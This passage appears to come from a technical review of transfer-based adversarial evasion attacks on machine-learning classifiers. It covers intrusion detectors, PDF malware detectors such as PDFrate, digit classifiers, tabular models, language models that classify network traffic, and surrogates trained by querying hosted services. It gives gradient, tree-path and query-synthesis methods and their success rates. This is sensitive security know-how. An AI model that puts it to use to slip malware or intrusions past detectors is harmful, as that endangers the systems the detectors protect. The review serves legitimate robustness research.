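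Fogla and Lee propose that the detector ignore byte sequences that add a lot to the scores of normal packets but little to those of blended attacks, since counting them mostly helps the attacker. Normal scores would then fall further than attack scores, so the owner could lower the threshold without causing more false alarms. Fogla and Lee left a detailed test for later work.

### Flow-based detectors, 2020 to 2026

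The detectors in the newer transfer studies classify *flows* rather than payloads. A flow is a summary record of a connection, with features such as duration, protocol and the number of bytes sent each way. These detectors also usually train on labelled examples of both normal and malicious traffic, so they are classifiers in the ordinary sense.

Attacks often transfer between intrusion detection classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) reports evasion rates above 90% against an SVM and a decision tree, and finds that the examples that evaded one classifier also evaded several others. The surrogate is often a neural network because the attacker can follow its gradient. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses a neural network to attack a random forest for this reason.

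Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, made the broadest of these comparisons, using 6.3 million flows, 18% of them malicious. Alatawi trained a small neural network as the surrogate, altered malicious flows with eight attack methods, and tested the altered flows on the surrogate and 14 other detectors. The table below shows some of the results. Its last column covers a test set that mixes altered and unaltered attacks, so it understates how well the altered ones evaded detection.

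| Detector | Unaltered attacks caught | Attacks caught in the mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate network | 92% | 57% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% |
| Decision tree | 97% | 69% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 97% | 74% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 98% | 87% |
| Logistic regression | 78% | 67% |
| Linear classifier with the SVM's loss | 82% | 73% |
| Second neural network | 91% | 80% |

The random forest lost almost as much as the surrogate, while the second neural network lost only a third as much. Losses also differed by a factor of two between the two versions of boosted trees, which add up many small trees trained to correct one another's errors. In this experiment, the type of learner was a poor predictor of how well an attack transferred.

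On average, the detectors labelled 41% of the altered flows as normal. This is a percentage of all altered flows, including those that a detector would have missed anyway. That matters most for the weakest detectors, one of which caught only 43% of attacks before any alteration. Alatawi also trained an ensemble of boosted trees on altered flows, which reduced the share labelled as normal from 41% to 3%. But the training flows came from the same surrogate and eight methods as the test flows. As with Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters, the attacker didn't adapt to the new defence.

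### Could anyone send the altered traffic?

Fogla and colleagues built packets that an attacker could send, whereas Alatawi altered the numbers in the flow records. Alatawi describes the results as a test of the features and does not claim that real packets could produce the altered records. A gradient attack on such records can easily create a connection that uses two protocols at once, or a yes-or-no feature with the value 0.3.

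*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The study used NSL-KDD, a standard set of labelled connections, and a neural network with three hidden layers as the surrogate. A filter then rejected any altered record that broke certain rules. For example, a record must have exactly one protocol, and its service and status flags must be ones that occur with that protocol. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid.

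Grini and colleagues then compared transfer before and after filtering. The table shows three of their attack methods. PGD takes many gradient steps and changes every feature, JSMA changes only a few influential ones, and C&W searches for a very small change. The figures are percentages for "severity", a term they don't define but which appears to mean a rate of successful evasion.

| Target | PGD, all | PGD, valid only | JSMA, all | JSMA, valid only | C&W, all | C&W, valid only |
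|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 54 | 2 | 36 | 26 | 36 | 26 |
| Decision tree | 38 | 2 | 37 | 23 | 33 | 23 |
| Random forest | 48 | 4 | 42 | 4 | 39 | 31 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38 | 1 | 35 | 44 | 35 | 26 |
| Convolutional network | 54 | under 1 | 24 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

PGD has almost no effect once the filter removes the impossible records, although it looks like the strongest attack without the filter. C&W keeps most of its effect on the four classical learners, and JSMA on three of them. Testing only PGD without the filter would have badly overstated the danger to all five targets.

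The exact numbers are less reliable. Without a definition of severity, we can't be sure whether the filtered figures are shares of the valid records or of all records. The rise from 35 to 44 for nearest neighbours suggests they are shares of the valid records, since removing records could hardly raise a share of the original total. The filter is also a weak test of validity, because it checks that a record is consistent with itself, but not that an attacker could generate the flow or that the attack would still work.

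Other studies build the limits into the attack. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) enforces network rules while crafting each example, and aims to measure transfer within and between learning techniques. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) uses a neural network as the surrogate to attack a random forest. It changes only the duration of a flow, its packet count and the bytes sent in each direction, all of which a sender can at least partly control.

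Validity also affects the choice of surrogate. Grini and colleagues chose their simple network because it produced more valid records than the more complex ones they tried. With a convolutional surrogate, four of the attack methods, including PGD, produced no valid records. *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises traffic from the classifiers that censors use, favours the more complex surrogate. In one of its comparisons, traffic shaped on the higher-capacity surrogate evaded an unseen classifier 84.2% of the time, against 72.6% for the simpler one. Grini and colleagues counted how many altered records were valid, while *NetGuise* measured how often altered traffic fooled the target, so an attacker might have to trade validity against evasion.

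## A surrogate trained on 100 files: evading support vector machines, 2013

The spam and intrusion attacks each depended on the form of one kind of detector, such as a table of word weights or a profile of byte frequencies. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues published a method that works on any classifier whose score has a computable gradient. An attacker who can't see the target can compute the gradient on a surrogate instead.

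Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces the idea to a failed attack. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and tried to evade it themselves. Their most aggressive attempt succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the kernel's curved boundary was too complicated for an attacker to work out. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones, and that the gradient already shows which features to change. Šrndić and Laskov also co-wrote the 2013 paper.

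Biggio and Roli also call it the first experiment to show that such attacks transfer, at least between classifiers that use the same algorithm but are trained on different data. The 2006 blending attack had already used a surrogate profile in much the same way, though against an anomaly detector and without gradients.

### Minimizing the surrogate's score

Let x⁰ be the malicious input and ĝ the surrogate's score, which is negative for inputs that the surrogate labels legitimate. The attacker solves this problem:

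minimize ĝ(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures the size of the change, and d_max is the perturbation budget. An attacker with perfect knowledge solves the same problem with the target's own score, g. Both versions are maximum-confidence attacks.

The attacker solves the problem by projected gradient descent, repeatedly stepping against the surrogate's gradient and correcting any step that exceeds the budget. Each step has the same length, and the attacker stops when a step barely lowers the score.

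Descent can fail by getting stuck at a point where the surrogate's score is still positive but no small step lowers it. It can also reach a region with hardly any training data, where the surrogate's score may be negative but doesn't reliably predict the target's.

When features are counts, the attacker can't take a step of arbitrary length. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack that instead changes the feature with the largest gradient entry among those the attacker can change, and skips any change that would raise the score.

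### The gradients of linear and RBF SVMs

A linear SVM's gradient is the same at every input and equals its weights, so the attack keeps raising the same feature until that feature reaches its maximum. Suppose a malicious file scores +3 on the surrogate, and the two keywords most typical of legitimate files have weights of −0.8 and −0.3. The attack repeatedly adds the first keyword, which lowers the score by 0.8 each time, and four additions bring the score to −0.2.

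If the target's score also starts at +3 but the keyword's weight is only −0.5, four additions lower the score to +1 and ten lower it to −2. The attack therefore transfers if the surrogate's top keyword also has a clearly negative weight in the target and the budget is large enough, even if some of the surrogate's weights are wrong.

An RBF SVM has this score and gradient:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

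∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ)

The sums run over the support vectors xᵢ. Each has a label yᵢ, which is +1 if it is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, and a weight αᵢ set in training. γ controls how quickly a support vector's influence fades with distance. A step against the gradient moves the input away from nearby malicious support vectors and towards nearby legitimate ones. Each support vector's influence changes as the input moves, so the best feature to change can differ from step to step.

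### The PDF experiment

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) describes PDF files as the most dangerous carriers of malware from 2010 to 2014. A PDF consists of objects, which contain keywords such as /JavaScript or /OpenAction. The attacker could add objects but not remove them, so keyword counts could only increase, and d_max was the number of keywords added.

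Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and split them at random, five times, into 500 for training and 500 for testing. The features were the counts of about 100 keywords, with each count capped at 100. For each target, they trained five surrogates of the same type, each on 100 files drawn from the test set and labelled by the target. They set the threshold to give 0.5% false positives and measured the share of malicious test files that the target missed as the limit on added keywords rose from 0 to 50. This share includes files that the target would have missed without any attack.

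An attacker with perfect knowledge could get almost every malicious file past the linear SVMs by adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. The attack usually raised the count of /Linearized, a keyword that marks files arranged for fast viewing online. The attacker could add at most 50 keywords and each keyword's count was capped at 100, so few attacks on a linear SVM can have needed to add a different keyword as well. The RBF SVMs were harder to evade.

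The attack succeeded only slightly less often with limited knowledge, although each surrogate had a fifth as much training data as its target. Biggio and colleagues show this difference only as curves, but *NetGuise* gives figures for a similar comparison between neural traffic classifiers. Its altered traffic evaded the surrogate used in training 89% to 94% of the time, and success was 5.8% to 14.4% lower against separately trained classifiers of the same design.

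Plain gradient descent worked poorly against neural networks, even when the attacker had perfect knowledge. A network's score, g, comes from a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its slope is proportional to g(1 − g). This product is 0.25 when g is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when g is 0.999. For many malicious files, the score was so flat that the descent stopped after a few steps. Adding a term that favoured regions dense with legitimate files gave the descent a slope to follow, and the networks became much easier to evade.

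A flat score is therefore weak protection. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker can train a surrogate with a smoother score and follow its gradient instead, as others later did to defeat defensive distillation, a defence for neural networks.

Each test set had only about 250 legitimate files, so a false positive rate of 0.5% means about one file, and a different sample could shift the threshold noticeably. The surrogates' training files also came from the test set, so about a fifth of the files the attacker disguised had already helped train each surrogate. Averaging over five splits and five surrogates reduces the effect of the small samples but not of this overlap.

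### What the attacker already had

The limited-knowledge attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, and had files from the same source as the target's training data. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues defend the assumption about features by arguing that a detector that is safe only while its features stay secret may fail badly once they leak, so a designer should test it against someone who knows them. Researchers still make similar assumptions. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the attacker knows the features and trains on public or matching data, but never queries the target and doesn't know its type.

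The surrogate SVMs also had weak regularization, with C at 100, which made them reproduce the target's labels closely. (Demontis and colleagues later tested whether a surrogate should be regularized more strongly.)

Training the surrogate on the files' true labels gave similar results to training it on the target's labels. The targets classified almost all the test files correctly, so the two sets of labels were nearly identical. An attacker could therefore have trained a surrogate about as good without querying the target. With a less accurate target, the labels would differ more often, and copying the target's mistakes might matter.

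### The same attack on a deployed random forest

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) tested the attack on a different type of target, using poorer data. The target was PDFrate, a public online service that classified PDF files with a random forest of 1,000 trees. Its score was the percentage of trees that classified the file as malicious. PDFrate used 202 features, of which its designers had described 135. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 of these freely and increase another 33.

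The attackers trained an RBF SVM as the surrogate because a random forest has no useful gradient. One version used PDFrate's own training files, which were publicly available. The other used malicious files from the scanning service VirusTotal and legitimate ones found through Google. This second SVM was 99.5% accurate on files from its own collection but only 61% on PDFrate's training files. It labelled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious attack files as legitimate before they were altered.

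Even this poor surrogate was useful for lowering PDFrate's scores. Before the attack, PDFrate gave all but three of the 100 files a score of 100%. A gradient attack with the density term reduced the median score to about 33% with the second surrogate and 29% with the one trained on PDFrate's own data. In both cases, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%. PDFrate had no official threshold, so these results don't translate directly into a transfer rate.

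Most of the drop in the median score from 100% was possible without the surrogate's gradient. Šrndić and Laskov also tried copying feature values from real legitimate files, using a local classifier only to pick the best of 30 copies. With their own collection of files, this simpler attack reduced the median score to 42%.

Šrndić and Laskov's experiment used working files, unlike the 2013 experiment. They inserted text in a part of the PDF that PDF readers skip but PDFrate scans, and used an analysis service to check that the files were still malicious. Because the features depended on one another, the finished file's features often differed from the ones the algorithm had computed. In one case the algorithm set the file size to −426,760 bytes, but the real file was 26,782 bytes.

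PDFrate's designers had proposed adding simulated attacks to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this defense worked well against the simulated attack, but that accuracy fell below 10% against a different one.

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) also attacked a random forest in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*. They trained a small neural network on the forest's labels and altered 1,195 test programs, about half of them malicious. The forest mislabelled at most 52.9% of the altered programs. It was 88.2% accurate before the attack, so up to 11.8 points of the 52.9% may be ordinary error. The 52.9% also includes harmless programs altered to look malicious, which a malware author has no reason to send. The changes were to 30 summary numbers for each program, so the test doesn't show whether anyone could build a working program with those values.

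### Surrogate RBF SVMs, 2017

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) studied when gradient descent fails on an RBF SVM. They first gave the attacker perfect knowledge and trained SVMs to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The table shows results for threes and fours. The last two columns give the percentage of attacked images that the SVM mislabelled within 30 steps.

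| γ | Accuracy without attack (%) | Three mislabelled as four (%) | Four mislabelled as three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.025 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 100 |
| 0.035 | 99.6 | 76.0 | 98.1 |
| 0.05 | 99.5 | 53.4 | 82.5 |
| 0.125 | 99.5 | 14.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 99.8 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

Accuracy hardly changes, but the attack goes from always working to almost never working. A larger γ makes each support vector's influence fade over a shorter distance. At a distance of 5 units, the exponential in the score is 0.78 when γ is 0.01, and about 0.000004 when γ is 0.5. If the gap between the two classes is wide compared with the distance over which this influence fades, the score is almost flat in the gap and descent gets stuck. The same attack always succeeded against linear SVMs.

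The SVMs with a large γ were less secure than they appear from these figures. When an SVM has a separate score for each of the ten digits, plain descent lowers the highest score, f₁, but may lower the second highest, f₂, too, so the label never changes. Han and Rubinstein lowered the ratio f₁/f₂ instead. With γ at 0.5, this raised the success rate on the ten-digit SVMs from about 24% to 100%. The method needs both scores to be positive, and it succeeded only 71.2% of the time on another set of digits, where f₂ was always negative. It also doesn't apply to two-class SVMs, so those in the table might still be hard to evade.

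Han and Rubinstein then used this stronger attack to test transfer. They trained five RBF SVMs on separate sets of 10,000 digit images, with γ at 0.5, and used each one as a surrogate for the others. The attacker altered each image 15 times. When the surrogate's label changed, f₁ and f₂ swapped places, so the attacker reversed the direction of the update to keep the image from going back and forth across the boundary. The table gives success rates as percentages of 800 test images.

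| Surrogate | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM 1 | 100 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 66.4 |
| SVM 2 | 68.0 | 100 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 67.9 |
| SVM 3 | 65.0 | 66.1 | 100 | 67.3 | 65.9 |
| SVM 4 | 65.3 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 100 | 65.3 |
| SVM 5 | 67.0 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100 |

Using a surrogate instead of the target lowered the attack's success rate by 28 to 35 percentage points, compared with a slight drop in the PDF experiment. The task may explain more of this difference than the amount of data or the kernel. A keyword found almost only in legitimate PDFs will stand out in nearly any sample of files, whereas information about a digit is spread over hundreds of pixels. A lack of data is an unlikely reason, since each surrogate had 10,000 images instead of 100 files. The kernel is also unlikely to be the reason, because linear SVMs gave similar rates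 of 54% to 71%.

These rates also overstate what an attacker could achieve without querying the target. An attack counted as a success if the target mislabelled any of the 15 versions of an image, but an attacker who can't query the target doesn't know which version to send. This may partly explain why the rates for linear SVMs are higher than the roughly 40% that Papernot and colleagues found.

Han and Rubinstein also used the five SVMs to attack an RBF network, a neural network with 600 units that each respond to inputs near a stored centre. Between 61.3% and 69.1% of the attacks succeeded. Attacking the network directly with the same method succeeded 74.1% of the time, so using a surrogate lowered the success rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points. But an RBF network, like an RBF SVM, adds up responses that fade with distance, so this is a mild test of transfer between different types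 of classifier.

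## Five learning techniques attacked through one another, 2016

Han and Rubinstein's RBF network worked much like the SVMs they used as its surrogates. A year earlier, Papernot and colleagues had compared five classifiers with far less in common: a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and the nearest-neighbour method. Most earlier studies of transfer had used a neural network as the surrogate, the target or both. Papernot and colleagues used each technique to attack all the others, and expected attacks to transfer well between every pair. About nine in ten attacks transferred for some pairs, but hardly any did for others.

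All the classifiers learned to label the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset in which black pixels are 0 and white pixels are 1. The network had four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, followed by two layers of 100 units.

### How to attack a tree

For the network and logistic regression, Papernot and colleagues used the *fast gradient sign method*, which takes the ℓ∞ gradient step just once:

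x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The nearest-neighbour classifier copied the label of the closest training image, so it had no gradient to follow. Attacks were therefore crafted on a smooth version in which every training image votes with weight exp(−distance²). A small change to the input shifts these votes slightly, so the same one-step method works.

The linear SVM computes ten weighted sums, one for each digit, and chooses the digit with the highest. To attack it, Papernot and colleagues took the weights for the correct digit, w, scaled them to length ε and subtracted them from the image:

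x* = x − ε · w / ‖w‖

This is an ℓ2 gradient step on the correct digit's score, and it ignores the other nine scores.

Attacking decision trees required a new method, which Papernot and colleagues believed to be the first of its kind. The attacker starts at the leaf that the image reaches, goes back up one test, and looks on the other side of that test for a leaf with a different label. If there isn't one, they go up another level and look again. Once they find one, they change the pixels tested on the path to that leaf.

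Suppose an image of a seven reaches a leaf labelled seven because a pixel near the centre is darker than 0.3, and a brighter pixel would lead to a leaf labelled nine. Brightening that pixel past 0.3 changes the label to nine. The method needs the whole tree but no gradient. It doesn't look for the smallest possible change, but it usually alters very few pixels.

### Five classifiers from each technique

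In the first experiment, the surrogate and the target always used the same technique. Papernot and colleagues split the training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one classifier per technique on each set, for a total of 25. They then altered the 10,000 test images to fool each classifier and counted how many of the altered images were mislabelled by each of the other four classifiers that used the same technique.

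Attacks transferred most often between logistic regression models, with rates above 94% for every pair. Neural networks came next, with rates of at least 49%. Attacks transferred less often between SVMs, between decision trees and between nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Similar weights explain the result for logistic regression. Goodfellow shows the weights of two logistic regression models that learned to tell threes from sevens on different subsets of MNIST. The weights look alike, so an image altered to exploit one model will usually exploit the other. A neural network can fit its training images in many more ways, so two networks can differ more.

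Papernot and colleagues suggest that SVMs did better because they train for a wide margin, and that trees and nearest neighbours did better because they aren't differentiable. But the attacks also differed in size. Those on logistic regression could move an image by as much as 8.4 in ℓ2, while those on the SVMs moved it only 1.5. Such a small change was apparently enough to fool the surrogate SVM, but it is less likely to cross the target's boundary. The tree attack has the same weakness, because it changes an image only enough to reach a new leaf.

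Some of the SVMs' apparent robustness may therefore come from a weaker attack. Han and Rubinstein's higher rates between linear SVMs are consistent with this, though their attacker had 15 tries per image. The nearest-neighbour result is harder to explain this way, because those attacks used the same ε of 0.3 as the ones on logistic regression.

### One classifier attacked through another kind

For the second experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained one classifier of each type on all 50,000 training images. They also added a sixth target, an ensemble of the other five that decides by vote. The surrogate and the target were therefore trained on the same data, an advantage most attackers can't expect to have.

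This time they matched the sizes of most attacks. They set ε to 0.25 for the one-step method and to 5 for the SVM, which gave an average ℓ1 change of 11.5%. They couldn't adjust the tree attack this way, and its average change was only 1.05%. If these percentages are averages per pixel, the total change over the 784 pixels is about 90 for the matched attacks and 8 for the tree attack.

Each figure below is the share of altered images that the target mislabelled, whether or not they had fooled the surrogate.

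| Target | Range over the five surrogates | Attacks crafted on logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% | 87.42% |
| Linear SVM | up to at least 91.43% | 91.43% |
| Voting ensemble | up to 44.14% | 44.14% |
| Neural network | 0.82% to 38.27% | no more than 38.27% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier also resisted most attacks. Logistic regression was a better surrogate than the network for every target except the network itself. This is one reason Papernot and colleagues later used logistic regression against commercial classifiers.

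*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, repeats the 2016 paper's conclusion that neural networks and nearest neighbours are more resilient to attacks crafted on other techniques. That conclusion needs qualifying for the network, because the range in the table includes attacks crafted on the network itself, and even with perfect knowledge the one-step method fooled it no more than 38.27% of the time. A classifier that an attack seldom fools directly will also look resistant to transfer, so a stronger attack might have shown the network to be more vulnerable.

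In the first experiment, by contrast, at least 49% of attacks transferred between networks. Those networks were trained on a fifth as much data and attacked with a slightly larger ε, and either difference could have made them more vulnerable.

The rates for the tree probably overstate how much the surrogate contributed. A single decision tree typically mislabels more than a tenth of unaltered MNIST digits, and those errors count towards its rates. A tree is also sensitive to changes in single pixels. If a node tests whether a black background pixel is brighter than 0.2, raising that pixel by 0.25 reverses the result, and a reversal near the top can send the image to an unrelated part of the tree. Random changes of the same size would reverse some of these tests too. The experiment has no comparison with random noise, so we can't tell how many of the tree's errors required a surrogate.

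Some of the altered images may no longer have shown the original digit. Papernot and colleagues describe a successful change as one that people can't notice, but a shift of 0.25 across most of an image is easy to see, even if the digit stays readable. Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of MNIST images that show different digits, excluding images of ones. In ℓ2, the closest pair was a four and a nine, 2.83 apart. The SVM attack moved images by 5, so its size alone doesn't guarantee that the digit stayed the same. The one-step attacks seem less likely to have changed the digit, since the closest pair in ℓ∞ was 0.76 apart.

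### Why the direction of attack matters

Swapping the surrogate and the target can change how often attacks transfer. At least 47.20% of the attacks crafted on the network fooled the tree, but at most 38.27% of those crafted on the tree fooled the network. A plausible reason is that the attacks crafted on the tree changed the images only about a tenth as much. Changing a few pixels may be enough to change a tree's label, but it barely affects a network that combines information from hundreds of pixels. The low rates for attacks crafted on the tree therefore don't show that trees make bad surrogates.

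*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) describes a fairer test, which uses the fast gradient sign method at the same ε for both SVMs and neural networks and includes random perturbations as a control. Each of its 50 networks was trained on 10,000 random MNIST images, and each classifier was the surrogate used to craft 1,000 altered test images. The results show that transfer can be lopsided even with the same attack method and ε. Attacks crafted on the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than random noise did, while attacks crafted on the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise.

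Part of the reason is that classifiers differ in how sensitive they are. Gradient alignment is the same in both directions, because the angle between two gradients doesn't depend on their order. But the damage also depends on the size of the target's gradient, as Demontis and colleagues later showed. The same step does far more harm to a classifier whose loss climbs steeply than to one whose loss hardly rises.

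### Why voting helped only partly

Voting is a possible defence because an attacker has to fool several classifiers at once. Fogla and colleagues had suggested a similar defence for intrusion detectors, but their models used independent features, whereas all five members of this ensemble used the same pixels.

Attacks crafted on logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. Even with the smallest possible overlap between these failures, both models were wrong on 78.85% of the images. Logistic regression was probably wrong on most of these images too, since the attack followed its gradient, making three wrong votes out of five.

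Yet the ensemble was wrong only 44.14% of the time, so the three must often have chosen different wrong digits. If the image shows a four and they vote for a nine, a seven and an eight, two correct votes from the network and the nearest-neighbour classifier are enough to win. If all three vote for a nine, they outvote the other two and the ensemble gets it wrong.

Voting therefore cut the error rate to about half that of the SVM or the tree. But the network alone was wrong on no more than 38.27% of the same images, so it would have been more accurate alone than voting with the other four. Papernot and colleagues attribute the ensemble's errors to the vulnerability of its members. Adding more classifiers helps little if they are easy to fool and tend to make the same mistake.

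### Trees and networks on tables of data, 2023 to 2026

Few people now classify digits with a single tree, but forests and boosted trees remain standard for tabular data. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) built a transfer matrix for nine classifiers on three tabular datasets, which cover loans, phishing web addresses and the survival of intensive care patients.

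The attack starts with gradient steps and then switches to a genetic search, which tries many altered versions and keeps the most promising. The search needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also works on trees, where it runs without the gradient steps. Every attack had the same size limit and had to obey rules about how features relate to one another. This makes trees easier to compare with other surrogates than they were in 2016. Attack sizes may still have differed below the limit, because the search also tries to keep changes small.

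The table gives part of the matrix for the loan data. RLN, VIME and STG are neural networks designed for tabular data, and TabPFNv2 is explained below. Each figure is the percentage of positive-class cases that the target still labelled correctly, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate | RLN | VIME | STG | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1 | 67.1 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
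| RLN | 0.0 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| VIME | 7.6 | 2.8 | 62.1 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| STG | 58.0 | 56.4 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 58.5 |
| Random forest | 40.3 | 53.4 | 63.8 | 27.5 | 42.1 |
| XGBoost | 30.3 | 50.7 | 63.8 | 39.2 | 10.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 24.7 | 47.5 | 65.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |

The random forest's column is the most surprising, because attacks through a surrogate did more damage than attacks with perfect knowledge of the target. The forest classified 27.5% of cases correctly when attacked directly, but only 6.5% when the attacks were crafted on VIME. This is probably because the direct attack had to rely on the search, while the attack on VIME could use a gradient. Šrndić and Laskov had used an SVM against PDFrate's forest for the same reason.

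The two tree ensembles were comparatively poor surrogates for each other. XGBoost still classified 42.1% of cases correctly under attacks crafted on the forest, compared with 10.2% under attacks crafted on VIME. A direct attack barely hurt STG, as with the network of 2016. STG was also the weakest surrogate for the other four classifiers in the table, which is unsurprising because most attacks crafted on it failed to fool STG itself.

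These patterns don't all hold on the other datasets. On the phishing data, the forest still classified 48.3% of positive cases correctly under a direct attack, and at least 76.3% under attacks crafted on any surrogate. On the hospital data, attacks crafted on RLN lowered the share it classified correctly only from 49.3% to 46.9%, while attacks crafted on TabNet, another neural network, lowered it to 11.9%, almost as far as a direct attack. We can therefore predict very little about how well attacks transfer from a network to a forest without knowing the data and the particular network.

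Rankings of networks are no more stable. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) finds a third network, TabTransformer, more resistant to transfer than RLN and VIME. But in Djilani and colleagues' phishing experiment, TabTransformer correctly classified only 13.9% of positive cases under attacks crafted on RLN, while VIME correctly classified 86.6%.

TabPFNv2 and TabICL, the two foundation models in the study, are already trained on large amounts of synthetic data. They can classify new rows using a table of labelled examples as context, without further training, so an attacker who has some examples can use either model as a surrogate immediately. On the hospital data, attacks crafted on TabICL lowered the forest's figure to 27.7%, compared with 33.6% for attacks crafted on XGBoost.

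Djilani and colleagues also used these models to measure how much it helps an attacker to have the target's own data. On the loan data, with TabPFNv2 as both surrogate and target, the target classified 9.2% of positive cases correctly when the attacker had its exact context. This rose to 32.6% when the attacker had a different set of examples from the same source, and to 46.0% with a tenth of the original context. On the hospital data, the corresponding figures were 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%, so having the exact examples mattered much less. The loan results suggest that transfer matrices may overstate the success of attackers who lack the target's data if the surrogate and target learned from the same examples, as they did in Papernot and colleagues' second experiment.

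Logistic regression still makes a good surrogate, even for much larger targets. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* compares it with XGBoost and a small neural network for attacking language models that classify network traffic. Over eight combinations of model and dataset, attacks crafted on logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those crafted on XGBoost 50.1%. The best surrogate varied. Against a LLaMA model on one dataset, logistic regression reached 56.6%, while the other two surrogates reached about 48%. Against a Qwen model on another, the small network reached 39.6%, ahead of logistic regression at 34.3% and XGBoost at 28.7%.

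## Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google: training the surrogate from the target's answers

The surrogates in the 2016 transfer matrices were each trained on at least 10,000 labelled digits. In the second half of the same paper, Papernot and colleagues gave the attacker only 100 images, plus the ability to send images to the target and see the label it returns. The attacker trains the surrogate on these labels. The attacker doesn't know the target's type, parameters or training data, and ignores any probabilities the service returns.

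### Choosing the queries

The method comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). The team first queried the target with random noise, but surrogates trained on the answers failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. Altered versions of real images worked better.

The attacker sends the 100 images to the target and trains a surrogate on the labels it returns. For each image, the attacker works out which pixel changes would most affect the surrogate's score for that label, and shifts every pixel by 0.1 accordingly. The target labels the 100 new images, the attacker trains a new surrogate on all 200, and the cycle repeats. The shifts follow directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the new labels help show where the target's boundary is.

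In the published formula, a positive step raises the score for the current label, which leads away from the surrogate's own boundary, and a negative step leads towards it. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) describe the same method with steps that raise the surrogate's loss, so the queries move closer and closer to its boundary. In the 2016 transfer paper, Papernot and colleagues reversed the sign of the step every three rounds. Repeated steps in one direction push many pixels past pure black or white, so the attacker has to clip them and the new images add little.

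The number of images doubles each round, so ten rounds take 100 · 2¹⁰ = 102,400 queries. To reduce the number of queries, the attacker lets the set double only three times, to 800 images. In each of the other seven rounds, the attacker alters only 400 randomly chosen images. The total is then 100 · 2³ + 400 · 7 = 3,600 queries.

### How often the surrogate and the target agreed

Papernot and colleagues first tried this on five targets of their own, one for each learning technique. The table gives the percentage of test images that the surrogate and the target labelled the same way.

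| Surrogate | Neural network | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
| Network, alternating steps | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| Network, alternating steps and sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |
| Logistic regression | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 38.44 | 70.74 |
| Logistic regression, alternating steps | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 34.14 | 71.02 |
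| Logistic regression, alternating steps and sampling | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 41.93 | 70.92 |

Agreement ranged from 65% to 89% for the four targets other than the decision tree. Sampling cut the queries in a ten-round attack by over 96% and lowered agreement by at most 7 percentage points on these four targets. The tree was much harder to copy, perhaps because its output changes in jumps.

SVM surrogates matched an SVM target on 79.80% of images, but a neural network on only 11.98% and logistic regression on 11.97%. Random guessing among the ten digits would match about 10%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how SVMs train and the boundaries they learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because the three targets are all fairly accurate, so they should give nearly the same labels to the first 100 images, and an SVM trained on those alone should match all three about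 equally well. Either the later queries ruined the surrogate or something went wrong in the experiment. Papernot and colleagues left SVM surrogates out of the attacks on hosted classifiers.

### Three hosted classifiers

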